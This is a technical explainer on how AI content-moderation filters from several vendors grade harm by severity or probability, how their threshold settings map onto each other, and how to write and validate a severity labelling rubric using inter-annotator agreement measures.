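| Sexual (S) | medical or educational | erotic, with no illegal acts | acts that may be illegal in real life | involving minors |
| Hate (H) | neutral mentions; quotations with commentary | derogatory stereotypes; support for hateful statements | threats and calls for violence | none |
| Violence (V) | neutral depictions in context | threats or support for violence | extremely graphic violence | none |

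The paper gives two reasons for ranking content this way. A call to kill everyone in a group can have different repercussions from a claim that the group is dishonest, so a filter should be able to tell them apart. The subcategories also reduced disagreement among the people labelling the training data.

This scheme separates some of the factors that Microsoft combines, but its ranks, like Microsoft's "medium", still mean different things in different categories. Sexual content ranks higher if it is illegal, and higher still if it involves a child. Hate ranks higher if it threatens violence. Violence ranks highest if it is described in graphic detail, so a plain death threat is V1 and a gory description is V2.

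The early model scored only the five main categories and the three gravest subcategories (S3, H2 and V2), so a customer couldn't distinguish S1 from S2. The current API keeps those three subcategories as sexual/minors, hate/threatening and violence/graphic, and has added others, such as harassment/threatening and self-harm/instructions. It returns a confidence score for each category, not a severity level, so the 0.38 that OpenAI's war film frame gets for violence/graphic doesn't mean the image is 38% graphic.

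A customer can still build a rough severity scale from the pairs by treating hate as one level and hate/threatening as the next. Unlike a single number, the pairs let the customer set a different threshold for each level and see which one triggered the flag. But the scores aren't constrained to follow this ranking. Harassment/threatening is by definition a kind of harassment, so it should never be the more probable of the two, yet in the war film example it scores 0.0022 and harassment scores 0.0012. Both scores are tiny, but the same inconsistency at higher scores could cause code to miss a threat if it checks the more serious category only after the parent has triggered a flag.

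### Why the gravest categories score lowest

In *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), OpenAI also reports how well its filter finds each category, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). To calculate it, a tester ranks all the test items by score, lowers the threshold step by step from the top, and plots precision against recall at each step. The area is 1 if every item that belongs to the category ranks above every item that doesn't.

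| Parent category | AUPRC | Graver subcategory | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| harassment | 0.832 | harassment/threatening | 0.637 |
| hate | 0.790 | hate/threatening | 0.711 |
| illicit | 0.747 | illicit/violent | 0.725 |
| self-harm | 0.841 | self-harm/intent | 0.826 |
| self-harm | 0.841 | self-harm/instructions | 0.673 |
| sexual | 0.950 | sexual/minors | 0.872 |
| violence | 0.875 | violence/graphic | 0.822 |

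All seven subcategories score below their parents. AUPRC depends on how common a category is, so the lower scores don't establish that the filter is worst at the content that matters most. If the filter ranked items at random, its AUPRC would be roughly the category's share of the test set, or about 0.10 for a category that makes up 10% of the items and 0.01 for one that makes up 1%.

Rarity also lowers the figure for a good filter, because precision falls as harmful content becomes rarer. In a random sample of prompts to OpenAI's models, Markov and colleagues found that 0.17% contained hate and 0.03% contained threatening hate, or 170 and 30 prompts in every 100,000. Suppose a filter catches 80% of each and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. For hate, it catches 136 prompts and wrongly flags about 100, a precision of 58%. For threatening hate, it catches 24 and again wrongly flags about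 100, a precision of 19%. Precision is lower for the rarer category at every threshold, so the area under the curve shrinks.

OpenAI's tests used public data rather than these prompts, and the developer sheet doesn't give each category's share of the test set, so outsiders can't work out how much of the gap comes from rarity. Some of the gap may reflect a real difference in performance, because a filter has fewer examples of rare content to learn from, and to find threatening hate it has to separate threats from hateful content that stops just short of a threat.

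A more severe category doesn't necessarily score lower. In one experiment on OpenAI's own traffic, relevant training data made far more difference to the scores than severity did. Markov and colleagues trained a model on 60,000 labelled examples from that traffic, and it scored 0.851 for threatening hate and 0.843 for hate as a whole. When they trained it only on public data, it scored 0.393 and 0.417, respectively.

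OpenAI published the sheet in June 2026, but the figures come from tests it ran in September 2024, when it released the model. It notes that the tests don't cover more recent datasets or models. The sheet links to the same public dataset that Markov and colleagues released, so it may be fair to compare the two sets of results. If so, the newer model is much better at detecting violence (0.875, up from 0.737) and harassment (0.832, up from 0.619), but no better at detecting hate (0.790, down from 0.797) or threatening hate (0.711, down from 0.727). A company that mainly worries about threats against minorities shouldn't assume that a newer model detects them better.

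### Qwen3Guard's "controversial" class

Alibaba's guard model has only three severity levels. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), by the company's Qwen team, defines unsafe content as harmful in most situations and safe content as harmless in most situations. The middle level, "controversial", covers content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on the application's standards.

The middle of the team's severity levels, "controversial", measures disagreement between two models. The team split the training data in half and trained both models on the first half, varying the mix of safe and unsafe examples so that one became strict and the other loose. Both models then labelled the second half, and the team marked every item the two disagreed on as controversial. The team then swapped the halves and repeated the process. An item therefore gets this label if it lies near the line between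 safe and unsafe, however much harm it could do. A mild insult and a borderline question about explosives could both qualify.

The customer chooses whether the middle category, controversial content, counts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The table below gives F1 scores for the largest version, which has 8 billion parameters, on four public sets of English prompts.

| Test set | Strict mode | Loose mode |
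|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |

Neither mode is better overall, because Aegis uses a strict labelling policy and OpenAI's set uses a permissive one. A filter that agrees with one will disagree with the other, which is a good argument for having a middle label. When the team trained a smaller version with only two labels, it scored 86.1 on Aegis and 70.2 on OpenAI's set. With three labels and the right mode for each set, it scored 90.9 and 80.2.

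The headline score is higher than a customer would get. The report gives the 8-billion-parameter model an average of 90.0 on seven sets of English prompts, but that average uses the better mode's score for each set. Averaging the published scores for each mode separately gives about 86 for both, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a rival guard model. A customer who knows how strict their own policy is can choose the right mode in advance and may do better than 86, but one who doesn't know could do much worse.

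Loose mode may also be much looser in some languages than in others. On a multilingual set of harmful prompts, switching from strict to loose lowered the F1 score from 92.1 to 74.8 in English and from 88.4 to 43.5 in Arabic. The model probably labels more of the harmful content as controversial in Arabic than in English, so loose mode would let more of it through. Anyone planning to use loose mode outside English should check how much content is labeled controversial in each language.

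### Hive's levels and the three cases again

Hive's *Text Moderation*, an undated guide, defines four severity levels, from 0 (benign) to 3 (most severe), for sexual content, hate, violence, bullying, drugs and weapons. For violence, the level depends largely on how direct the language is. "I will" followed by a serious violent act is level 3, while "I want to" or "someone should" followed by the same act is level 2. Jokes and neutral descriptions are level 1. This is easier to apply than Microsoft's mixture, although a person who writes "someone should" can be just as dangerous as one who writes "I will".

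Some of Hive's categories give a 3 if the content is present and a 0 if it isn't, with no scores in between, so a 3 doesn't always mean the content is severe. These categories include phone numbers and spam as well as self-harm and child exploitation. A message containing a phone number therefore gets a 3, the same score as a realistic death threat. A dashboard that displays the highest score across all categories would rank the two messages equally.

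Hive also resembles Microsoft in how it treats speech that defends minorities. It rates statements that defend a group against stereotypes as hate level 1, above neutral mentions. It rates a message that condemns a slur while quoting it as level 2, the same level as a negative stereotype.

The table below applies each vendor's definitions to the three cases. The Microsoft column follows the company's published definitions and examples. The other columns are interpretations rather than test results.

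| Case | Microsoft | OpenAI | Qwen3Guard | Hive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech defending a minority | hate 1 or 2: safe or low | no match | probably safe | hate 1 |
| Plea for help with thoughts of self-harm | self-harm 3: low | possibly self-harm/intent | probably safe | bullying 1, violence 2, possibly self-harm 3 |
| Advice on killing a stranger | violence 5: medium | illicit/violent | unsafe | probably violence 3 |

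The plea for help gets the widest range of results, even within Hive's filter. Hive lists serious thoughts of suicide under bullying level 1 and mentions of suicide under violence level 2, and it returns a 3 for self-harm if it detects a plan. OpenAI's self-harm/intent label is the most useful for a service that wants to help the writer, because it identifies the writer as the person at risk. But OpenAI defines it as harming oneself or intending to, so a message about thoughts alone might not trigger it. Of the four vendors, only Microsoft has definitions that clearly allow for content more severe than the advice on murder.

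## Telling severity scores from probability scores

In Microsoft's filters, "low", "medium" and "high" describe how severe the content is. In Google's Gemini API and Amazon's standard filter, the same words describe how likely the content is to be harmful. Google Cloud grades both severity and likelihood. The names of the filter settings are also inconsistent. "High" blocks the most at Amazon and the least at Microsoft, so a customer who copies that setting from Amazon to Microsoft could go from the strictest filter to the loosest.

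### What each vendor grades

| Filter | Scale | What it grades | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety and Foundry | safe, low, medium, high | severity | June 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, standard filter | none, low, medium, high | probability, which Amazon calls confidence | undated |
| Amazon's InvokeGuardrailChecks API | 0 to 1, in steps of 0.2 | "severity", meaning closeness of match | June 2026 |
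| Gemini API | negligible, low, medium, high | probability | October 2026 |
| Google Cloud | the same four levels, plus a number from 0 to 1 | probability and severity, separately | July 2026 |
| OpenAI moderation API | 0 to 1, plus a yes/no flag | probability, which OpenAI calls confidence | November 2026 |

Microsoft's filter gives no measure of certainty. According to Microsoft, for each of the four main harm categories, Foundry returns a severity level and a true-or-false value for whether it filtered the content. The classifier has to pick one level even when two are about equally likely, so a customer can't tell a high-confidence "medium" from a low-confidence one.

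Google's sample Gemini API error for blocked content contains neither a harm category nor a score. But developers who test prompts in Google AI Studio, the company's web tool, can see both the category and the probability by hovering over the "Content blocked" message.

Converting every vendor's result to a number between 0 and 1 doesn't make the results comparable. If a developer divides Azure's levels by 6, medium becomes 0.67. An OpenAI score of 0.67 would look the same on a dashboard, but it could be a moderately confident classification of a mild insult.

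### Amazon's confidence and "severity" scores

Customers set up a guardrail in advance with Amazon's standard filter, and Amazon does the blocking. AWS's undated guide, *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, defines the filter's levels as confidence that content is harmful, so a statement rated high for hate is very likely to be hateful. In the guide's example, one statement is rated high for hate, medium for violence, low for insults and none for sexual content.

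InvokeGuardrailChecks, the score-only API that AWS launched in June 2026, returns a "severity score" with only six possible values. None of them falls between 0.65 and 0.8, so blocking at 0.65 or above gives the same result as blocking at 0.8 or above.

It's unclear whether this score measures severity. In AWS's *GuardrailChecksContentFilterResultEntry*, a reference page for programmers, higher values mean greater severity. But AWS also defines the score as how strongly the content matches the criteria for a category, and a minor harm can be a strong match. For example, "You are so stupid" could score 1.0 for insults. A customer can check by sending the API some mild but unmistakable insults and some vicious ones. If both groups score 1.0, the score can't separate them.

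The same API returns a confidence score for personal information. AWS's *Example configurations, results, and scores* shows a violence check and an email address check that both return 0.8. The violence score measures how closely the text matches the violence category, while the email score measures how sure the model is that it has found an email address. Code that applies one threshold to every score would treat these as the same measurement.

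### OpenAI's score and its hidden flag limits

OpenAI returns a probability score and a true-or-false flag for each harm category, but neither its guide nor its June 2026 developer sheet states the score at which a flag turns on.

Two examples suggest that the limit differs between categories. In the war film example from OpenAI, the image scores 0.377 for violence/graphic, but the API doesn't flag it for that category. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user describes an image that the API flagged for violence at 0.350. If the same model version produced both results, the limit would be 0.350 or lower for violence and above 0.377 for violence/graphic.

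Someone else in the thread wrote that the limits aren't 0.50 and that OpenAI probably tuned them by hand. The tuning claim is a guess, but the flag at 0.350 rules out a limit of 0.50 for violence, at least in the version the user tested.

The first user also wondered whether a sexual score of 50% meant pornography or a woman in a short skirt, which mistakes a confidence score for a severity score. The user was considering a rule that allows flagged images scoring below 0.5, to publish harmless pictures of weapons or skulls. That rule would let through the images the model is least sure about, and some of those could be worse than the images the rule blocks.

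A customer can estimate the limits by logging scores and flags together. In each category, the limit lies between the highest score without a flag and the lowest score with one. The estimate may become outdated, because OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind the API and warns that policies based on scores may need recalibration.

OpenAI has changed its position on whether customers can read its moderation scores as probabilities. *OpenAI Content Filtering Low/Medium/High vs. Moderations API*, a page on Microsoft's documentation site, quotes an older OpenAI warning that the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities." When it released the current model in 2024, OpenAI announced in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* that it had calibrated the scores to reflect the likelihood of a match.

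The developer sheet doesn't help check that claim. The only performance figure OpenAI gives there for each category is the AUPRC, which depends on the order of the scores, not their size. Halving every score would turn a 0.9 into a 0.45 and greatly change the calibration, but the AUPRC would stay the same. A customer who needs real probabilities has to compare the scores with labelled messages.

### Working through Google Cloud's sample response

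Google Cloud's filter gives each response a probability score and a severity score in every harm category, then converts each score to a level. The table below shows the scores from a sample response in Google Cloud's guide, as of July 2026. The last two columns show the results of the strictest setting, "block low and above", for each category.

| Harm category | Probability | Severity | If either score counts | If only probability counts |
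|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.110, negligible | 0.285, low | blocks | passes |
| Dangerous content | 0.954, high | 0.434, medium | blocks | blocks |
| Harassment | 0.111, negligible | 0.190, negligible | passes | passes |
| Sexually explicit | 0.229, negligible | 0.091, negligible | passes | passes |

The two methods disagree only about hate speech. The filter rates the response as very unlikely to be hateful, but rates the possible harm as low rather than negligible. In this sample, the filter for dangerous content would block the response anyway. If the customer had turned that filter off, perhaps for a video game, whether the user sees the response would depend on the method.

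Google calls the two methods SEVERITY and PROBABILITY. The first name is misleading, because the guide describes a method that uses both scores and blocks when either one reaches the threshold:

blocked = (probability level ≥ threshold) or (severity level ≥ threshold)

Switching from PROBABILITY to SEVERITY can therefore block more content but not less. Suppose a customer wants to allow mild insults, and the filter rates an insult as high probability and low severity. Both methods block it, even at the loosest active setting, "block only high".

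To let the insult through, the customer would have to write a different rule, such as blocking only when both scores are medium or higher. This rule would need a setting that returns the scores without blocking anything. Google Cloud has one, BLOCK_NONE, but doesn't offer it to all customers. The OFF setting also blocks nothing, but it returns no scores.

### Where Google's severity levels begin

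Google doesn't publish the scores at which one severity level ends and the next begins, but the samples in its guide narrow them down.

| Severity level | Scores printed with it |
|---|---|
| negligible | six values from 0 to 0.190 |
| low | 0.285 |
| medium | 0.308 and 0.434 |
| high | none |

If all the samples come from the same version of the filter, low begins between 0.190 and 0.285, medium begins between 0.285 and 0.308, and high begins above 0.434. The levels therefore don't split the scale into equal quarters, which would make 0.434 low instead of medium. A developer who assumed equal quarters would underestimate the severity of some content.

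The samples may well come from different versions of the filter, though. Google ties the filter to the model version and may change it for future models. The 0.308 is from a Python example in Google Cloud's guide. In the June 2026 copy of the guide, the example requests Gemini 2.5 Flash. By July it requested Gemini 3.5 Flash, but the printed scores were identical to the last digit. Google apparently updated the code without running it again, so the scores probably don't come from the model the code now names. The 0.285 is from the sample response above, which names no model.

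The guide also says both scores are rounded to one decimal place, but some scores in the samples have eight or more digits. Rounding would turn both 0.285, which is low, and 0.308, which is medium, into 0.3. Some samples also omit the severity score when the level is negligible. Logs should therefore include the level as well as the score, and code should handle a missing score.

### Which score Google counts

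Google's products and documentation disagree about which score decides.

| Where the customer sets the filter | What counts | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini API | probability only | October 2026 |
| Google Cloud console | probability only | July 2026 |
| Google Cloud's API, according to the guide | both scores by default | July 2026 |
| Google Cloud's API, according to the reference page | probability by default | August 2026 |

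The first two rows describe separate ways of using the filter, so they don't contradict the others. But a customer who tries out a setting in the console, Google Cloud's web interface, is testing a filter that ignores severity. The same setting could block more once the customer's software calls the API.

The last two rows do contradict each other. Google Cloud's reference page, *SafetySetting*, gives PROBABILITY as the default method, while the guide gives SEVERITY. The reference page is probably out of date. Google Cloud used the same wording in October 2025 on a page marked as part of a documentation set it no longer updates. The June copy of the guide also listed PROBABILITY as the default for models older than Gemini 1.5, so the reference page may describe how the API once worked.

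Another Google Cloud reference page with the same title suggests a third possibility, that the threshold applies to either the probability score or the severity score, depending on the method. SEVERITY would then ignore probability. The dangerous content in the sample response would pass at "block only high" because its severity is medium, whereas the guide's rule would block it for its high probability.

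Customers should set the method explicitly rather than rely on the default. If they choose SEVERITY, they should test whether "block only high" stops a response with high probability and medium severity.

The threshold also needs an explicit setting, because the guide lists OFF as the default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models but further down marks "block medium and above" as the default. Customers should also check which text the filter covers. According to Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)*, the adjustable filters work only on responses, whereas the Gemini API can also block the user's input.

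### When "High" blocks the least

Amazon's settings describe the strength of the filter. The stronger the filter, the less confident it has to be before it blocks.

| Amazon filter strength | Blocks content with this confidence | Allows content with this confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | all levels |
| Low | high | none, low, medium |
| Medium | medium, high | none, low |
| High | low, medium, high | none |

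Amazon uses the same words for the confidence level and the filter strength, which makes its logs easy to misread. AWS's *GuardrailContentFilter* lists both as fields of a result, along with the action. An entry with low confidence, high strength and the action BLOCKED means that the filter estimated harm was fairly unlikely but blocked the content because the customer had chosen the strictest setting. Someone who notices only "HIGH" and "BLOCKED" might report it as a serious violation.

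Each of Microsoft's settings is named after the lowest severity the filter flags, so High is the loosest active setting. Both companies' systems make sense on their own, but Microsoft has described its own backwards on several pages.

The June 2026 table labels Low "least restrictive" and High the "most restrictive setting", although it describes High as "Flags only the most severe content." Microsoft repeats both labels in its overview of guardrails. The troubleshooting section of that page explains that legitimate content may be blocked because the severity level is too restrictive, and gives "High blocking" as the example. A customer who follows this advice and moves from High to Medium will block more legitimate content.

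Microsoft makes a riskier version of the mistake in its setup instructions. It advises customers to start with a restrictive filter and relax it later, by beginning with "higher severity thresholds" and adjusting downward. But a customer who starts at High would get the loosest active filter, which would let through everything rated low or medium, including the advice on killing a stranger.

The descriptions of what each threshold flags are almost certainly right and the labels wrong. Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, as of December 2025, calls filtering at low, medium and high severity the "strictest filtering configuration". It says the default setting, medium, blocks medium and high severity but lets low through. A customer can quickly check this by setting the hate threshold to High, sending a message that the filter rates as medium, and seeing whether it gets through.

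The labels matter most when a company has several guardrails. In Foundry, an agent's guardrail completely replaces the one on its underlying model. In Microsoft's example, the model's violence threshold is High and the agent's is Low. The agent has the stricter filter on its users' messages, but someone who trusts the labels would think it has the looser one.

### Converting settings by what they block

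The table below matches settings by how many levels they block.

| What the setting blocks | Foundry threshold | Amazon strength | Gemini API and Google Cloud API | Google Cloud console |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| top level only | High | Low | block only high | Block few |
| top two levels | Medium | Medium | block medium and above | Block some |
| top three levels | Low | High | block low and above | Block most |
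| nothing | Off, for approved customers only | None | off | Off |

Microsoft and Amazon use the same name for only one row, Medium. Amazon's newer API doesn't fit in the table because the customer picks a number. A lower threshold is stricter in that API, as it is at Microsoft. OpenAI's flag doesn't fit either, because nobody outside the company knows its limits.

Two settings in the same row can still block different messages, because some filters' levels measure probability and others measure severity. The earlier examples were an obvious but mild insult (high probability, low severity) and a likely joke that would be a grave threat if meant (low probability, high severity). The next table shows what each filter would do with them if the customer blocked the top two levels everywhere.

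| Filter | Obvious, mild insult | Unlikely, grave threat |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry | passes | blocks |
| Amazon, standard filter | blocks | passes |
| Gemini API | blocks | passes |
| Google Cloud, both scores | blocks | blocks |

Foundry and Amazon disagree about both messages, even though both filters are set to Medium. Real filters may differ less. A severity classifier might rate the threat lower if it could be a joke, and a probability classifier might give severe content a higher probability because it is usually more explicit. But a company that moves from Amazon to Foundry and keeps the Medium setting should expect mild insults to get through more often, and check whether its moderators now receive ambiguous threats more often.

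## Writing a severity scale and labelling to it

A company whose policy doesn't match any vendor's scale has to write its own. The definitions are only part of the work, because a scale is useful only if different people who read the same text choose the same level. A workable procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the dimensions of harm, meaning the features that make one text worse than another.
2. Define every level for each harm category.
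3. Write examples for both sides of each boundary between levels.
4. Have several people label the same sample without seeing each other's answers.
5. Measure how often they agree, and find out which levels they confuse.
6. Rewrite the definitions that caused the confusion, then label a new sample.

Yin and colleagues' paper on the guard model BingoGuard gives an unusually complete example, with the rubric for each of its 11 harm categories.

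### Choosing the dimensions

The BingoGuard team, most of whom worked at Salesforce, chose seven dimensions with the help of ethics specialists from industry and universities.

| Dimension | Less severe | More severe |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | educational | malicious |
| Content | discussion | instruction, then endorsement |
| Impact | one person | a group or society |
| Context | harmful only on some readings | harmful on every reading |
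| Subjectivity | facts and statistics | opinions |
| Attitude | warning | neutral, then supportive |
| Graphic detail | absent | present |

They applied these to violent crime, sex-related crime, sexual content, hate, non-violent illegal activity, profanity, privacy, intellectual property, self-harm, misinformation and weapons. Each category has a level 0 for safe responses and four levels of harm. Some of the wording resembles that of Azure's scale, which the team consulted.

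Dimensions can conflict, as they do in Azure's definitions. Under BingoGuard's rubric, labellers give an ambiguous text the lowest level that any plausible reading would get, so an answer about consuming "coke" is treated as being about the soft drink unless it clearly means cocaine. But the rubric has no rule for a response that gives detailed hacking instructions and warns the reader not to use them, which is severe on content and mild on attitude. Anyone writing a scale should settle such cases in advance. Instructions should probably outrank attitude, because a warning doesn't make them harder to follow.

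### Defining the levels

The privacy rubric is one of the clearest. The table below paraphrases it.

| Level | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | educational discussion of privacy threats | an account of past data breaches |
| 2 | general or fictional information about invading privacy | a film plot about hacking; methods without usable detail |
| 3 | detailed instructions for invading a person's privacy, or real personal data | how to put someone under illegal surveillance |
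| 4 | actionable instructions with endorsement, or information that could harm many people | how to break into a government computer system |

Most steps on the scale add usable detail, so a labeller can ask how much closer the response brings a reader to doing the harm. The step from 3 to 4 also changes the victim from one person to many, which makes the boundary harder to apply because a response can meet one condition and not the other. For example, enthusiastic, fully usable instructions for stealing one person's medical records could reasonably be labelled a 3 or a 4.

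Other rubrics in the set plainly contradict themselves. In the self-harm category, the definition of level 3 includes actionable instructions for suicide, but its examples exclude suicide, and level 4 covers detailed instructions for suicide. A proofreader who checks each definition against the text around it would catch such errors before labelling starts.

The levels also aren't comparable across categories. A response that reproduces song lyrics without a citation is level 4 for intellectual property, the same "extreme risk" level as instructions for making nuclear weapons. Azure's scale has the same problem.

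### Writing boundary examples

Most of BingoGuard's printed examples are typical cases, which labellers would probably get right anyway. Labellers need more help with texts that fall just above or below a boundary. A good way to write these is to change one thing in a single text.

Yin and colleagues do something similar in their introduction, which describes five answers to a question about building a bomb. The mildest is a refusal. The next condemns bombings and mentions their history, the third outlines the process in general terms, the fourth gives steps, and the fifth adds links to materials and encouragement. Because the question stays the same, a labeller can see what in the answer raises the level.

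The same method works when only the request changes. *Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) pairs a photograph of a frayed lifting sling with two requests. A user who wants to lift a load with the sling should get a warning, while a user who wants to show it in a lesson, with no load attached, can get ordinary help. A labeller who sees only the first request might conclude that every picture of damaged equipment needs a warning.

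### Labelling independently and measuring agreement

Yin and colleagues tested their rubric by having at least three people label each of 200 responses from a test set of 988. The labellers are described as six independent annotators in the paper's main text, but as five of the authors in its appendix. If the appendix is right, people who hadn't worked on the project might agree less.

Each labeller chose the best level, could add a second choice if unsure, and could explain the decision. Second choices take little effort to collect and help when revising the scale. If many labellers hesitate between levels 2 and 3, the definitions of those levels need revising, even where the first choices match.

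Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two judges, was 0.53. The ordinal version of another measure, Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.67. Alpha is read in the same way as kappa, except that it also considers the size of each disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

In the ordinal version, a disagreement counts more the further apart the two levels are. If labellers use all levels equally often, its weight is the square of the number of steps between the two levels. A split between levels 1 and 4 then counts nine times as much as a split between levels 1 and 2.

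Suppose two pairs of labellers each rate 100 responses, use levels 1 to 4 equally often, and disagree about 30 responses. Anna and Ben are always one level apart when they disagree, and Carla and Dev are always two levels apart.

| | Anna and Ben | Carla and Dev |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 30 | 30 |
| Size of each disagreement | 1 level | 2 levels |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Ordinal alpha | 0.88 | 0.52 |

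BingoGuard's alpha is higher than its kappa, which suggests that many of its labellers' disagreements were between nearby levels. That is reassuring about the order of the levels, but a small disagreement still matters if it crosses the blocking threshold. If a site blocks responses at level 3 and above, the choice between levels 2 and 3 determines whether a response appears, but the choice between 3 and 4 does not. A team should also convert the labels to "block" and "allow" at each threshold it might use, and calculate kappa for those two labels.

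Someone then has to settle the disputed labels. For their own data, He and colleagues had two people label each item and a language model assess it separately. If the people disagreed, or if they agreed but the model didn't, a lead adjudicator and a second model each proposed an answer. Three people who hadn't labelled the item then voted on the proposals without knowing which was the model's. The items sent to adjudication included 932 on which the two people had agreed but the first model had not.

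After revising the definitions, the team should test them on new texts. Labellers who have already discussed a text will probably agree about it the next time, even if the definitions have not improved.

### Testing existing filters against the scale

A test set that people have labelled by severity can show which levels a filter misses. Yin and colleagues ran several models on their 988 responses and measured the share that each model flagged as unsafe. In the table, GPT-4o is a general-purpose model from OpenAI, and the others are guard models.

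| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 10.2% | 46.4% | 77.3% | 75.3% |
| WildGuard | 6.5% | 50.0% | 86.0% | 83.4% |
| ShieldGemma | 14.7% | 69.9% | 93.6% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 21.1% | 68.5% | 93.4% | 93.3% |
| BingoGuard | 19.3% | 75.2% | 95.2% | 96.7% |
| *Number of responses* | *128* | *302* | *299* | *259* |

Llama Guard 3 did slightly worse at level 4 than at level 3, but with fewer than 300 responses at each level, the two-point gap could easily be chance. The large differences are between levels 1, 2 and 3. A single detection rate for the whole set (58.6% for Llama Guard 3) would hide these differences and would change if the set contained more mild responses.

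The low rates at level 1 aren't necessarily failures. Many policies would allow, for example, a level 1 response that declines to suggest targets for a mass shooting, calls the idea unethical and discusses prevention. When Yin and colleagues added level 1 responses to the training data, BingoGuard improved on their own test but got worse on other benchmarks, perhaps because other policies treat such responses as safe. They therefore left level 1 out of BingoGuard's safe/unsafe training. Counting only levels 2 to 4, Llama Guard 3 caught 66% of the responses and BingoGuard caught 89%.

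BingoGuard also had an advantage on the test set because some of its training data resembles it. That data includes responses by models that the team had fine-tuned on examples from the same pool as the test set.

The team also checked whether a model's confidence rises with severity. Llama Guard 3's average probability of "unsafe" was above 0.9 at every level and didn't rise steadily from level 1 to level 4. This average presumably covers only the responses that the model flagged, since a model that missed 90% of level 1 responses can't have averaged above 0.9 across all of them. If so, the model's confidence in the responses it flags is a poor guide to how severe they are, although severity does affect whether it flags a response, at least up to level 3.

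Individual scores can track severity poorly. MD-Judge, another guard model, gave a probability of 0.26 to a level 4 response that cheerfully recited a white supremacist slogan, and 0.25 to the level 1 response about preventing mass shootings. For 279 questions, the test set contains several responses at different levels. Llama Guard 3's probabilities did not match the order of severity for 56 of these questions (20%), and BingoGuard's own did not for 80 (29%).

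BingoGuard's separate severity output did better, with an average F1 score of 78.4 across the levels, compared with 54.3 for GPT-4o with five examples in its prompt. The paper's own comparison doesn't support its abstract's claim that severity training improves detection of harmful responses. Leaving out the severity task changed the main model's detection scores by less than half a point.

All of these results come from synthetic responses. The team fine-tuned a language model to answer harmful questions, had chat models rewrite each answer to fit the four levels, and asked people to keep the rewrites that matched. Real chatbot answers may not fit the levels as neatly, so human agreement and detection could both be lower on real traffic. Some categories are also too small to test separately, such as profanity, which has only eight responses.

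### Whose judgement the scale records

High agreement may only mean that the labellers share a background. BingoGuard's rubric reflects the views of the people who wrote it and the specialists they consulted. For *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online*, Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues (2021) asked a wider group what makes harmful content worse. They interviewed 52 people and had them sort cards describing types of content by severity. Forty were experts, mostly in content moderation and platform policy, and the other 12 were ordinary social media users in North America.

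The interviews produced four types of harm (physical, emotional, relational and financial) and eight dimensions of severity. Of these dimensions, intent and scale resemble ones in BingoGuard, but urgency and vulnerability have no counterpart there, probably because BingoGuard grades what a chatbot wrote rather than the situation of the people affected.

Scheuerman and colleagues also compare how different professions judge severity. US criminal law distinguishes planned from unplanned killing, police dispatchers rank calls by immediate danger, and mental health professionals consider how long symptoms last and how much they disrupt a person's life. Because these rankings serve different decisions, a plea for help from someone with thoughts of self-harm, which Azure rates as low severity, could go near the top of a dispatcher's queue. Anyone writing a scale should therefore first decide whether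 it will be used to choose what to remove, whom to punish or whom to help.

Severity ratings also vary with the rater's nationality. Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries about 66 types of harmful content. Each person rated a random half of the types. For each type, they named a fine for the poster and a sum that Facebook should spend on removing the content immediately.

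The countries agreed most about the worst and the mildest content and disagreed more about what lay between. Marijuana sales had the widest spread of rankings. The highest and lowest national rankings were 45 places apart for both sexualisation of minors and depictions of self-injury. Still, the rankings had a lot in common, with correlations between pairs of countries ranging from 0.63 for Egypt and Vietnam to 0.89 for India and the Philippines.

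Part of the disagreement in the middle is probably noise. Each type received only about 100 ratings per country, and where the average ratings are close together, a small error can move a type many places in the ranking. But a company operating in several countries should still expect the most disagreement over its middle levels, and should include labellers from each country when it tests them.

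The way researchers ask about severity also changes how far apart harms appear. On Jiang and colleagues' five-point question about how upsetting the content was, the US average for child exploitation imagery was 1.9 times the average for clickbait. When severity was measured in money, with no upper limit, the average for child exploitation imagery was 15 times that for clickbait. They conclude that severity grows exponentially from the mildest type to the worst, and that a scale with a fixed top hides this. Another possible explanation is that neither question measures the true distance.

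### Agreement across languages in 2026

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) compares labellers on a much larger scale. Native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets from eight languages and four English-speaking countries as hateful, offensive or neutral. Three people labelled each tweet, and their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.50 overall. Two people then divided the hateful tweets into violent and non-violent, a simple severity judgement, with a pooled Cohen's kappa of 0.65. The table below shows some of the samples.

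| Sample | Hateful, offensive or neutral | Violent or non-violent hate |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| German | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Indonesian | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| English | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| Spanish | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| India | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| United States | 0.64 | 0.39 |

The US labellers were among the most consistent at separating hate from other content and the least consistent at separating violent from non-violent hate. A team that tests only its safe/unsafe labels could therefore miss a problem with its severity levels. The violence figures are less certain, though, because hateful tweets are rare, and the US sample had only 137.

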